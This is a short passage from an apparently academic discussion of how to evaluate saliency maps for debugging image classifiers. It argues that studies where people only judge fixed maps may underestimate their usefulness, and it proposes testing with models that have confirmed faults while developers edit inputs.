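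A more serious limitation is that none of these experiments let participants act on what they saw. The researchers in the X-ray and horse studies could edit an image and run the model again. Someone who can do that needs the map only to decide what to test, and can discard a wrong idea after one test. Experiments that only ask people to judge a fixed set of maps may therefore underestimate how useful maps are to developers.

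Real debugging is also harder than these experiments in one respect, because the fault may appear in only a few images that nobody has picked out. Idahl and colleagues propose a shared collection of models with confirmed, natural-looking faults, so that researchers can measure whether and how quickly people find them. Researchers could test the maps' benefit directly by giving developers these models, with and without maps, and letting all of them edit inputs.
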